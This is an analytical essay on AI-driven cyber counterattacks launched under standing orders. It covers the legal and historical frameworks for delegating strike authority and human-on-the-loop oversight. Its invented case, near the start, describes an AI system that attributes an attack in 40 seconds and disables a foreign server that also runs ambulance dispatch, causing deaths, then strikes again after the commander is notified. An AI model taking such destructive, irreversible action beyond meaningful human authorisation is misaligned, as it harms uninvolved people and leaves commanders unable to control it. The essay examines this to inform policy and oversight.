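# Automated cyber counterattack under standing orders: authority, human review and the commander who is told afterwards

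## What an automated cyber counterattack is

A cyber counterattack disrupts or damages computers outside the defender's own networks in response to an attack. It is automated when software selects and carries out the strike without a person approving that particular strike first. Permission comes from a standing delegation, in which a superior authorises a subordinate in advance to act in a described class of cases without asking each time. When the subordinate is an AI system, the commander may learn of a strike only through after-the-fact notice, a report that arrives once the strike has taken effect.

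### One's own network and somebody else's

A cyber counterattack changes a machine that belongs to someone else, who may live in another country and may have had nothing to do with the original attack. A defender who blocks an internet address, isolates an infected laptop or shuts down their own server has not counterattacked, however fast the software worked, because these measures change only machines that the defender runs.

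A counterattack targets a machine outside the defender's own network. The official word "defensive" is broader. The US Congressional Research Service (2023) describes defensive cyberspace operations as passive and active measures that forces conduct both inside and outside the Defense Department's network. Actions other than counterattacks can also have outside effects. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) points out that isolating an electrical substation may disturb neighbouring systems, possibly across a border. That disturbance is a side effect of what the operator did to its own equipment, rather than its target.

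The case for acting in seconds is clearest on the defender's own network. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that a smart grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. The number of attacks adds to the pressure to act quickly. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that the service brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon in April 2026. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* includes a later description of the exercise by Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser. In the scenario, an adversary launches thousands of autonomous attacks at once, and analysts could not handle that many one at a time.

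Supporters of a fast strike on the attacker's server extend the same reasoning. Blocking the server's address closes only one route into one network. The attackers can return by another route, send new instructions to the malicious software, or move on to another victim. They can also abandon the server within minutes, and defenders then lose the chance to stop the attack at its source.

The extension is weaker than the original argument. Malware that is already wiping disks may need no further instructions. In that case, disabling the server that delivered it saves nothing on the infected machines, and only isolating them helps. An outside strike can still prevent the next wave, but defenders may have minutes rather than seconds before it comes.

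### An invented case

The following case is invented. Five months ago, a general signed a standing order that lets an AI system strike back at cyberattacks without further approval. At 02:14 one night, malware starts wiping a military network under the general's command. Within 40 seconds, the AI system attributes the attack to a hostile State's military unit and disables the server it judges responsible. That server also runs ambulance dispatch for a whole region, and people die because it is down. At 02:31, the general receives a message about the strike. At 02:50, the system disables a second server by the same reasoning.

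Two versions differ only in setting. In the peacetime version, there is no armed conflict, and both servers are in a third State, neither the defender nor the State the system blames. In the wartime version, the two States are already fighting, and the servers are in the enemy State.

The intervals matter as much as the events. The general hears of the first strike about sixteen minutes after it happens. The system keeps running, and the second strike comes nineteen minutes after the general is told of the first.

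### From detection to report

A cyber counterattack involves seven steps between the first sign of an attack and the commander learning of the response: detecting the attack, attributing it, choosing a target, choosing an effect, launching the counterattack, assessing the result and reporting it. Either people or software can carry out each step.

*Detection* changes least, because software already does much of it. The main risk is a false alarm, which on the defender's own network interrupts some users' work until an administrator lifts the block. When a false alarm sets off a strike, it harms an uninvolved third party.

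*Attribution*, working out who carried out an attack, changes much more. It involves at least three questions: which machine sent the malware, who was controlling that machine, and who that person was working for. Network data may answer the first in seconds. The other two usually require other evidence, such as intercepted messages or records of earlier campaigns, and analysts can spend weeks on them. A system that answers in 40 seconds has to rely heavily on whether the code or route matches what a known unit has used before, which opponents can imitate. An analyst can also reply that nobody knows yet, but software can do the equivalent only if its designers provided for it. One common design computes a confidence score and acts when the score passes a threshold that someone set long before the attack.

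*Choosing a target* means deciding which machine to attack once the culprit has been identified. A person with time would want to know what else runs on the server. Software can check that too, if records exist and it was designed to check them, but one server may host many customers, and the attack traffic may not show that one of them dispatches ambulances. In the invented case, people would die even if the attribution were entirely correct.

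*Choosing an effect* means deciding how severely to disrupt the target. The defender might slow a server down, cut it off for ten minutes or erase it. An officer who doubts the target is the right one can pick the mildest of these and watch what happens. An AI system will do the same only to the extent that its designers gave it reason to prefer a mild effect to one that is certain to work.

When people are in charge, someone has to give the order to launch, and until then anyone in the room can raise a doubt. Software strikes once the score passes the threshold, with no such pause unless engineers build one in. The decision a person would once have made at 02:14 now depends on a signature from five months earlier and a set of technical settings. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe this as a shift of authority from human approval to system design.

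In the next stage, *assessment*, the system can check whether the server still responds and whether the wiping has stopped. It cannot detect an unanswered emergency call unless someone has connected it to a source that reports such calls. By the measures it has, the first strike in the invented case may well count as a success. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe AI-driven defence as a cycle in which the system adapts later assessments to the outcomes of earlier actions. If the only recorded outcome is "server offline", that adaptation makes a second strike more likely.

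The commander's position depends on *reporting*, although it looks like the least important of the seven. An officer who wants to strike usually has to ask somebody for something, so superiors tend to hear of the plan beforehand. With software, engineers and commanders choose as part of the design who receives the report, how soon, and whether the system holds further strikes until somebody replies. In the invented case the system does not hold them, so the message at 02:31 does not by itself prevent the strike at 02:50.

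### Fixed rules, AI systems and the people who watch

Automatic responses differ in what they delegate. A fixed rule specifies one response to a given event, such as blocking any machine that sends a known piece of malware. A lawyer can read the rule and work out in advance what will happen whenever its condition is met. An autonomous cyber system, as the term is used here, assesses the circumstances and chooses among several permitted responses. The lawyer can still check the list of responses and the limits on them, but cannot tell from the list which one the system will choose in a given case.

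Yazdinejad and colleagues also draw the line at the point where the system gains discretion over the response. Tools that follow a fixed playbook, or that wait for a person to confirm, make execution faster but take no decisions of their own. As of July 2026 they judged that fully "agentic" defence, in which software selects its responses without a person in real time, was still largely conceptual or at an early stage. According to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda, AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps of their own) now plan, sequence and carry out complex work in both attack and defence. The two accounts are compatible because Yazdinejad and colleagues are concerned with what operators of critical infrastructure have been willing to switch on, which lags well behind what the software can do.

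Both designs have risks. A fixed rule launches a counterattack against whatever meets its condition, so an opponent who learns the condition can trigger it on purpose. A system that chooses is harder for both the opponent and the commander to predict.

The software can also run under different kinds of human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, actions go ahead unless the person watching stops them. A human on the loop is useful only if there is enough time to step in between the system's choice and its effect. Someone with 40 seconds to notice, understand and object is much less likely to stop a strike than someone with ten minutes, though the same label fits both. The general in the invented case was neither in the loop nor on it for the first strike.

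Software that follows a fixed rule and an AI system with wide freedom to choose its actions can each operate without supervision or require a person's approval before acting.

### MonsterMind

The idea of a cyber counterattack without human involvement reached the public in August 2014 through a *Wired* magazine interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) the year before. Snowden told the writer James Bamford about a programme code-named MonsterMind. His account is the only public source on the programme. The news reports that week all derive from it, so they do not corroborate it.

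Snowden said the software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks from abroad, and block the attacks. It would then, in the words of The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014), "fire back to take out the perceived attacker" without specific authorisation from anyone. How far the work had got is unclear. The Register wrote that the NSA had developed the software, while the *Wired* report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, described it as "in the works". The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, and a spokeswoman said only that Snowden should return to the United States and face the charges against him.

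Snowden objected that an automated counterattack could hit the wrong target, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries and can forge its apparent origin. He imagined someone in China making an attack look as if it came from Russia, after which "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". According to The Christian Science Monitor, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had already concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction on a system was impractical and quite likely unconstitutional. Snowden raised a similar legal concern about MonsterMind, because the NSA would first need access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad in order to recognise attacks.

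The hospital example shows one of several ways a counterattack can hit the wrong party, and they call for different safeguards. With spoofed traffic, the defender strikes a machine that the attack never came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’ Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers* reports another of Snowden's warnings, about botnets, which are collections of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. In that case the attack does come from the machine, but its owner is also a victim. Better tracing helps against spoofing but doesn't protect the owner of a hijacked computer. The ambulance server in the invented case may truly be the attacker's instrument and still do work on which lives depend, so only knowing what else runs on it would have helped.

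Sean Sullivan, a consultant at the security company F-Secure, doubted that the plan was worthwhile. He told Infosecurity Magazine that a counterattack is useful only against an adversary with something to lose, and that North Korea, for example, had few connected systems to strike. He thought the agency would achieve more by spending a fraction of the money on finding and removing vulnerabilities. His objection applies more strongly to retaliation than to a strike meant to stop an attack in progress, whose only purpose may be to disable one server.

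Snowden's account does not show whether MonsterMind followed fixed rules or could choose among responses. Software in 2014 was far less able to make such choices than software in 2026, but the danger he described does not depend on that ability. A simple rule that strikes back at the apparent source of an attack is enough to hit the hospital.

### What the US Army is building in 2026

Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command has dedicated funding for AI programmes for the first time in 2026, and that its first AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into offensive as well as defensive operations. The Army is already developing parts of an automated counterattack in two projects. One responds to attacks but stays on the Army's own networks, while the other enters an adversary's networks, though no public document describes it as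 a response to an incoming attack.

The first is Project Griffin. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the Army's August 2026 request to industry. Agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions against threats that human analysts cannot answer fast enough. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, said the Army now responds "at the human speed" and needs to respond at machine speed. The permitted commands fall into seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities.

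The request also describes in some detail how a human on the loop would supervise the system. Administrators must be able to set and adjust the confidence thresholds that govern each level of response. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds, an "undo" function that reverses commands already given, and a complete record of every action. These controls make good sense on the Army's own network but would work badly for a strike outside it. A kill switch stops only actions that are still pending, and an undo function might restore a foreign server but could not reverse harm caused while it was down, such as an ambulance not being sent.

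Sok also worried that attacks on the agents themselves would expose the Army in a new way. This concern grows with the agents' reach, because anyone who took over a system authorized to strike outside the network could use it to launch such strikes.

More than 100 companies applied, and the Army chose two, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*, from the trade outlet MeriTalk, dates the announcement to 26 October. The pilot is small, with a combined value of $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). In his statement on the choice, Pugh said the Army would scale up network "disruption" as well as defence, and "disruption" could cover more than firewall blocks and patches. In August he had said that the agents would respond together with a human operator,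 "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. For now, a person checks all of the agents' work at Army Cyber Command, its commander said in October, according to MeriTalk.

ECHOTRIBBLE, the second project, is a weapon. Drawing on documents that the Army had circulated to potential contractors, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* that Army Cyber Command wants AI agents to identify and "neutralize" targets in an adversary's computer systems. A question-and-answer document for vendors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising can mean disabling a threat completely or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. Someone will therefore have to decide whether to delegate the choice of effect, which can range from a brief interruption to permanent loss.

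The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, the non-profit organisation that runs the effort with the Army (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*). Operators can set initial triggers that fix what the agents attack and where, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. This kind of human control comes before the mission, as it does in a standing order.

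Companies sent in 65 papers, and five companies presented their ideas. On 8 October the Army's technology centre and its partner picked one bid. According to slides from June, a prototype is due around 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, since Stanciuc reported in October that the contract was still to come. It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists.

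Experts who spoke to Biddle doubted that such agents would show the judgement the task needs. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* repeats a comparison with a 19-year-old Marine corporal by William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation. Marcellino said armies trust the corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to sense when not to shoot, and he did not think publicly available AI had that knowledge. This is an expert's opinion, not a test result, and the Army may end up using models that differ from public ones. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, said an agent might reach its target but, on the way, take down an American water utility whose systems the adversary was using as a command post. Better judgement would only partly solve that problem. Army Cyber Command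 did not answer Biddle's questions, which included how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

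## Who authorises a counterattack in advance

The general's standing order in the invented case is a delegation, in which someone with the authority to take a certain kind of action permits a subordinate to take it in their place, within stated limits. Delegation passes authority down the chain of command, but the superior remains responsible for having given the permission, for the limits they set and for their choice of recipient, whether or not they have also committed a crime. The subordinate is responsible for how they used the permission.

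Nobody can delegate authority they do not hold. A general can therefore authorise a counterattack in advance only within the limits of the permission received from above, which must include permission to delegate. A superior can also withdraw a delegation at any time.

A delegation can be limited by target, effect, place and duration, and a subordinate who exceeds any of these limits acts without authority. The order in the invented case has hardly any such limits. A limit on targets could have excluded every server whose other users the system could not identify. A limit on effect could have allowed only interruptions of up to ten minutes. Confining strikes to the hostile State's territory would have excluded both servers in the peacetime version, where they are in a third State. A 90-day expiry would have ended the order about two months before the attack.

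### Eisenhower's authorisation of 1957

The best-known precedent is President Dwight Eisenhower's authorisation of 22 May 1957, which allowed US forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without a fresh order from him. In their 2017 book chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers compare it with the case for delegating cyber operations. They call this kind of advance authorisation pre-delegation, another name for a standing delegation.

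The instructions listed the events that would allow commanders to act. Even after a listed event, commanders could act only "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the President or by someone with power to act for him.

The general's order has no such condition. If it had one, the system might still have made the first strike, 40 seconds after the malware began wiping the network. It could not have made the second strike, because the general had received a message at 02:31 and had nineteen minutes to answer a question.

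Eisenhower had alternatives to a standing delegation when preparing for a surprise attack on Washington. Presidential succession passes the whole office to the next person in line, but Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of successors would have been ready to manage a nuclear war. Command could instead have passed automatically to the next most senior officer, but several people might then have believed they were in charge as communications failed and returned. A standing delegation left legal authority with the President. He could make it as narrow as he liked and take command back once he could give orders again, although Feaver and Geers expect taking it back to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

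The main weakness of authorising a launch in advance is that the commander could give an unauthorised order that nobody further down could tell from a genuine one. A commander who must be able to act when no orders come from Washington needs to hold everything required for a launch, so no lock can depend on a code kept there, and the safeguard was the commander's integrity. An AI system with permission to strike also needs its tools and access in place beforehand, so the Army's worry about attacks on its own agents matters a great deal for a system that can reach outside its network.

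Commanders did not all understand their authority to launch nuclear weapons in the same way. Up to seven senior officers held this authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. In 1959 Eisenhower, who had written parts of the commanders' instructions himself, asked Thomas Gates at the Defense Department to have the commanders briefed so that all agreed on "the letter and the spirit" of them.

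An order written in advance can also direct the response at the wrong country. By 1968 a plan named Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing, which avoided the need to establish which of them had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

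Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation much stronger for defensive nuclear weapons, such as air-defence missiles, than for offensive ones. An air-defence missile was useful for only a few minutes and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Eisenhower still worried about the effect on allies. Like an air-defence missile, a cyber counterattack may have to be launched quickly, but it takes effect on somebody else's territory, as an offensive weapon does.

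Governments also had to decide how much to reveal. Publishing some of the conditions helps deter an enemy, but publishing too many shows the enemy how to evade them. Britain's answer was the "letter of last resort", the prime minister's handwritten instructions to a submarine commander. The letter stays in a safe, and officials normally destroy it unread at the end of the tour. US officials reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the delegations of the 1950s, but it is not publicly known whether any remain.

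### What carries over to cyber operations

Feaver and Geers compare cyber operations to nuclear weapons in three respects: speed, surprise and specialisation. Malicious code can do its damage before a commander has collected the evidence, let alone consulted a minister. The most dangerous attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about. Political leaders seldom understand the technology well enough to direct a response during an attack, so they may come closer to the outcomes they want by setting them out calmly beforehand.

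Surprise also counts against delegation, because nobody can write careful conditions for answering an attack that nobody can foresee. Feaver and Geers conclude that a cyber delegation may have to be looser than a nuclear one. The invented case shows the danger of a loose delegation, since the order to strike back at cyberattacks covers an attack the general never imagined and a server the general had never heard of.

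Feaver and Geers expect cyber commanders to have a harder time than their nuclear predecessors in persuading political leaders to delegate, for two reasons. First, cyberattacks are harder to attribute. It is clear where a ballistic missile came from, whereas most cyber investigations end at a hacked and abandoned computer. Second, there is less need to delegate. Eisenhower accepted the risks because the alternative might have been a country unable to answer a nuclear attack. Cyberattacks do not threaten anything on that scale, their effects are often temporary, and the President will normally still be alive and within reach.

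The chapter says in one place that attacks travel at close to the speed of light, and in another that they proceed at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can intervene. Both can be true of the same attack, since an intruder may spend months inside a network and then wipe it in a minute. It is better to ask a commander for permission during those months, if the defenders notice the intruder.

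Projects such as ECHOTRIBBLE are meant to take over much of the human planning behind an aggressive counterattack, which weakens part of Feaver and Geers's 2017 argument. They thought such a counterattack might not need a standing delegation, because the planning would take long enough to leave time to ask for authorisation. They also suggested that cyber defence might need automated authority and not merely delegated authority. This describes the general's system well, but they meant it for defensive actions. Their example of a large response without firm attribution is also defensive. In 2008, after malicious code had reached US Central Command's networks, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide without ever establishing for certain who was responsible.

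Feaver and Geers propose an order of preference for the rare cases when there is no time to consult before a counterattack. The defender should first try to discard the hostile traffic before it arrives. In the most serious cases, Cyber Command might end only the malicious process on the attacking computer. Shutting down the whole computer comes after that, because the computer may also serve public health or another country's infrastructure. They would allow action against the immediate source of an attack even if nobody knew who was behind it, but would require firm attribution for any significant retaliation. During the operation, the defender could tell the computer's administrator and the police of the country concerned.

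The system in the invented case went straight to the last step in this order of preference. It disabled the whole server without notifying its operators, who might have switched ambulance dispatch to another machine.

### PPD-20 and NSPM-13

American presidents have delegated more of the authority for cyber counterattacks to lower levels of government since 2012. Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which President Barack Obama signed in October 2012, kept most of that authority at the highest levels. The directive was top secret, but The Guardian published it in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it.

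PPD-20's category of "defensive cyber effects operations" closely matches the cyber counterattack. It covered operations outside the government's own networks to protect against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack. The directive required the President's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included loss of life, serious damage to property and significant retaliation against the United States.

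The directive also allowed the Secretary of Defense, or another department head with the right powers, to order an "emergency cyber action" if there was no time to obtain the President's approval. That official had to determine that the action was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or damage of lasting national importance, and that defending the network or calling in law enforcement would not be enough in the time available. The action had to be non-lethal in purpose and consequence, unlikely to have significant consequences, and no larger or longer than the threat required. The official had to report it to the President as soon as feasible.

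PPD-20 therefore already allowed the President to be told afterwards, but a named senior official first had to examine the particular emergency and make the required findings. If the general in the invented case had been an American acting in 2012, PPD-20 would not have permitted the standing order, because it gave the emergency power to department heads and required them to judge each case.

In August 2018 President Donald Trump replaced this system with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The memorandum is still classified, so its contents are known only from current and former officials and reporters. According to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*, the memorandum delegated authority to the Secretary of Defense to conduct timely cyber operations and included procedures to keep agencies from interfering with one another's work.

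In 2021 Gary Corn, formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, pointed out that the official who receives the authority also runs the coordination and approval process, which the National Security Council at the White House had previously run. Corn thought this change essential because letting other departments block a decision gives them power over it without making them accountable for it. His argument supports delegating to an official who can be questioned about the result, but it gives much weaker support for removing officials from the decision altogether.

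Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators in April 2025 that NSPM-13 had increased the ability to carry out cyber operations tenfold. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports a total that averages about 22 missions a day. The count includes support for other commands as well as offensive and defensive work, so it does not show how many missions disrupted foreign computers. With this many missions, a Secretary of Defense has reason to pass authority further down the chain of command.

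How far down the chain of command this authority extends is not public. The available accounts establish that the Secretary can receive it, but not whether a general can, or whether anyone may write a standing order covering attacks that have not yet happened. An American general who signed the order in the invented case would need a further delegation from the Secretary, which no published document confirms.

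Some still find the system slow. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that when Cyber Command wants to consult other agencies at night or at a weekend, most of their staff are offline, so the command must either break the framework or wait. An attack at 02:14 would come during those hours. The obvious remedy is a duty officer in each agency, and the official thought faster coordination might help more than a new framework. Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, blamed the rules of engagement for holding US forces back. Other experts told DefenseScoop that since 2018 the main obstacle had been a shortage of trained people, not of authority. If they are right, AI agents appeal partly because they can replace scarce operators, and looser rules would not remove the shortage.

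A revision of NSPM-13 has been under discussion since 2025. At her confirmation hearing for Pentagon cyber policy chief that May, Katherine Sutton said it was time to re-evaluate the 2018 measures because of faster attacks and AI. In December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four unnamed people as saying the White House would re-examine the memorandum. The new cybersecurity strategy came out in March 2026 but left specific policy directives to a later plan, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). The White House appears to have announced no revision since then, although it could change the classified memorandum without announcing it.

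Other governments publish even less. Feaver and Geers report that in 2015 the French defence ministry described cyberspace as strategic and placed operations there under the "highest level" of decision-making in Paris. Taken literally, this means that a general could not issue a standing order, but the highest level still could.

### Section 1642 and the right to shoot back

Congress added a statutory authority in August 2018, in section 1642 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The section applies when the "National Command Authority", traditionally the President and the Secretary of Defense, determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. The National Command Authority may then authorise the Secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to take appropriate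 and proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter those attacks. The section requires reports to Congress afterwards.

DefenseScoop describes the provision as essentially an authorisation to use force in cyberspace. Corn puts more emphasis on a legal change Congress made in 2018. Before then, other agencies could object that a secret cyber operation was covert action, which needs a separate presidential process. Congress greatly weakened that objection by classing such operations as a traditional military activity.

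Section 1642 is useful for the invented case because it separates two kinds of attribution. The leaders must decide that a State is running a campaign, and they can take weeks and use every intelligence source they have. Their decision partly settles who is responsible before the next attack begins. Someone must still establish that the new attack belongs to that campaign and that the server involved is part of it. The system in the invented case had 40 seconds to do all of this. An advance finding against the hostile State would have made the system's first conclusion more plausible, but would have provided no information about the ambulances.

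The section also limits targets roughly, by naming four States. The term "foreign cyberspace" is not confined to those countries, so it could cover a server in a third State. The section permits American officials to act under American law, but the third State's rights depend on international law.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell armed forces when and how they may use force, contain a much older standing delegation that requires no finding about any State. Under the standing rules of the US armed forces, a unit's commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. A patrol under fire can shoot back without calling headquarters. The general might argue that the malware was a hostile act and the strike was return fire.

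Corn told DefenseScoop that the principle is "murkier in cyber" because it's unclear which cyber activities cross the legal thresholds and how far a response might escalate. Other sources told the outlet that presidential policies had over time limited advance permission for offensive cyber measures to defined circumstances. The general therefore cannot assume that the soldier's permission also covers a cyber counterattack.

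The comparison also fails because the cyber defender can see less than a patrol under fire. A patrol usually shoots at the people who are shooting, and stops when they stop. The server in the invented case may have been relaying instructions from somewhere else, and the system could not see what else the server was doing. The defenders could also have protected the unit without a strike, by isolating the infected machines. Feaver and Geers accept the analogy with troops who pursue attackers beyond their base, but they would let the pursuer disrupt or destroy the adversary's computers only when nothing else would stop a grievous attack on the United States.

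### Written approval for private firms

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies take part in offensive cyber operations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) calls American companies a "critical offensive cyber advantage". The targets are foreign criminal organisations that attack Americans by computer, not foreign militaries.

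The memorandum controls each operation much more tightly than NSPM-13 does, as far as is known. One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must approve every operation in writing before it begins. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* reports that the directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it can lose if it breaks its contract.

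According to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*, a company must stop at once and notify the Justice Department if an operation mistakenly touches an American person or American infrastructure, or exceeds its approved limits. The presidential memorandum protects companies from federal prosecution but not from civil claims for collateral damage. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's client alert, concludes that the requirement of express written approval seems to exclude private "hack back", in which a company strikes its attacker on its own initiative.

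A company running the general's system under these rules could not have launched either strike. Nobody had approved the first one in writing, and once the operation had cut off an ambulance service, the company would very probably have exceeded its limits and had to stop well before 02:50. The published record contains no equivalent duty for the military to stop.

The rationale for the difference is that action against criminal groups can usually wait a few days for the paperwork, and companies are outside the military chain of command, so no superior can discipline them. But the approval covers a "package" of operations, and the directors might sign one that lets the company's software choose which server to target and when. That would be a small standing delegation. How much control the written approval provides then depends on how narrowly the directors draft it.

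### Whether software can hold authority

Each of these instruments passes authority from one person or institution to another. Under the general's order, the chain ends with software, and there are two ways to understand that last step.

On one view, the system is a tool and both strikes are the general's own acts. The general made the decision five months ago and the software carries it out, as a naval mine carries out the decision of whoever laid it. The general has passed no authority to the software, so it does not matter that software cannot hold any.

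On the other view, the general delegated a decision to the software. At 02:14 the software alone determined which State to blame, which server to disable and how badly to damage it, because the order had not settled these questions. An officer in its place could have asked what the general was trying to achieve, refused an order that looked unlawful, or faced a court martial for a reckless choice. Software cannot hold authority in this sense, so on this view it could not validly receive the delegation, and nobody authorised the strike on that particular server.

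The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". An AI system is not an individual, so it cannot be a link in the chain. Supporters of both views can accept this, because the general is the last link and holds all the authority if the system is a tool, whereas if it has taken over a decision, the chain ended at the general and the choice of server was made outside it.

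The argument that software cannot hold authority is weaker when it rests on understanding. Eisenhower wanted his commanders to share the spirit of his instructions as well as the letter. The AI agents of 2026 can work from a purpose stated in ordinary language, and might apply a general's intentions more faithfully than a tired lieutenant would. Accountability is a stronger basis for the argument because a superior can reprimand, dismiss or prosecute an officer, and the officer knows this beforehand. Engineers can retrain a system or switch it off, but that repairs a fault without holding anyone to account.

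Treating the system as a tool has the advantage that every strike has a human author, but it makes it harder to say what the general decided. When the order is a fixed rule, the decision is clear from the text. In the invented case, the decision amounts to "disable whichever server the software finds responsible, with whatever effect it selects". The general did decide that, and in doing so accepted results that the general had no means of knowing, including what happened to the ambulance server.

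Whether the system can be described as a tool depends on how much the order leaves open. If the order fixes the possible targets, the worst permitted effect, the territory and the expiry date, the software has little left to choose and the description is convincing. The fewer limits the order sets, the more the description becomes a formality. The better rule for a military is to treat the system as a tool and refuse any order too vague for that to be true. The general's order would not pass, since it leaves nearly everything to the software except the requirement that an attack come first.

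The second strike, at 02:50, differs from the first whether the system is seen as a tool or as a delegate. By then the general knew of the first strike and had the power to stop the system, so the authority for the second no longer rested only on a five-month-old signature. In those nineteen minutes the general chose to leave the tool running or, if the decision had been delegated, declined to take it back.

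### Weapons rules that leave out cyberspace

The main American rules on machines that select targets do not cover the general's system. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in January 2023, expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever such a system uses force.

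The exclusion matters because the directive contains the limits that the general's order lacks. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. The directive would therefore require limits on place and duration for a drone but not for a system that disables servers abroad, though other rules, including classified ones, may impose them on such a system.

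The drafters had good reason to leave cyberspace out. They wrote for weapons that fire at people and vehicles, while many cyber tools only collect information or repair a network. Location is also harder to define when traffic crosses several countries in a second. These differences justify different rules for cyberspace, but it still needs rules because a counterattack that shuts down ambulance dispatch can kill people.

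NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for a modest revision of the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the update, and therefore whether the directive still excludes cyberspace.

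NSPM-11 covers AI across the national security agencies, with no exception for cyber systems. It calls for systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The general's system partly fails this test because it could detect that a server was offline but not that emergency calls were going unanswered. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that clause concerns civil liberties and privacy, not the use of force.

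Another proposal would change the definition of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if a separate drone delivers the explosion. This fits the view of the system as a tool and gives that view practical consequences, since weapons must be tested and reviewed before use. The proposal concerns conventional strikes, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a cyber counterattack, where software is often the only thing to review.

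US military doctrine has begun to anticipate more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future envisages a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

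A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply describes present practice, so it does not contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future. The chapter also does not authorise anything, so a commander who wanted to hand target selection to software would still need an order from someone with the power to give it.

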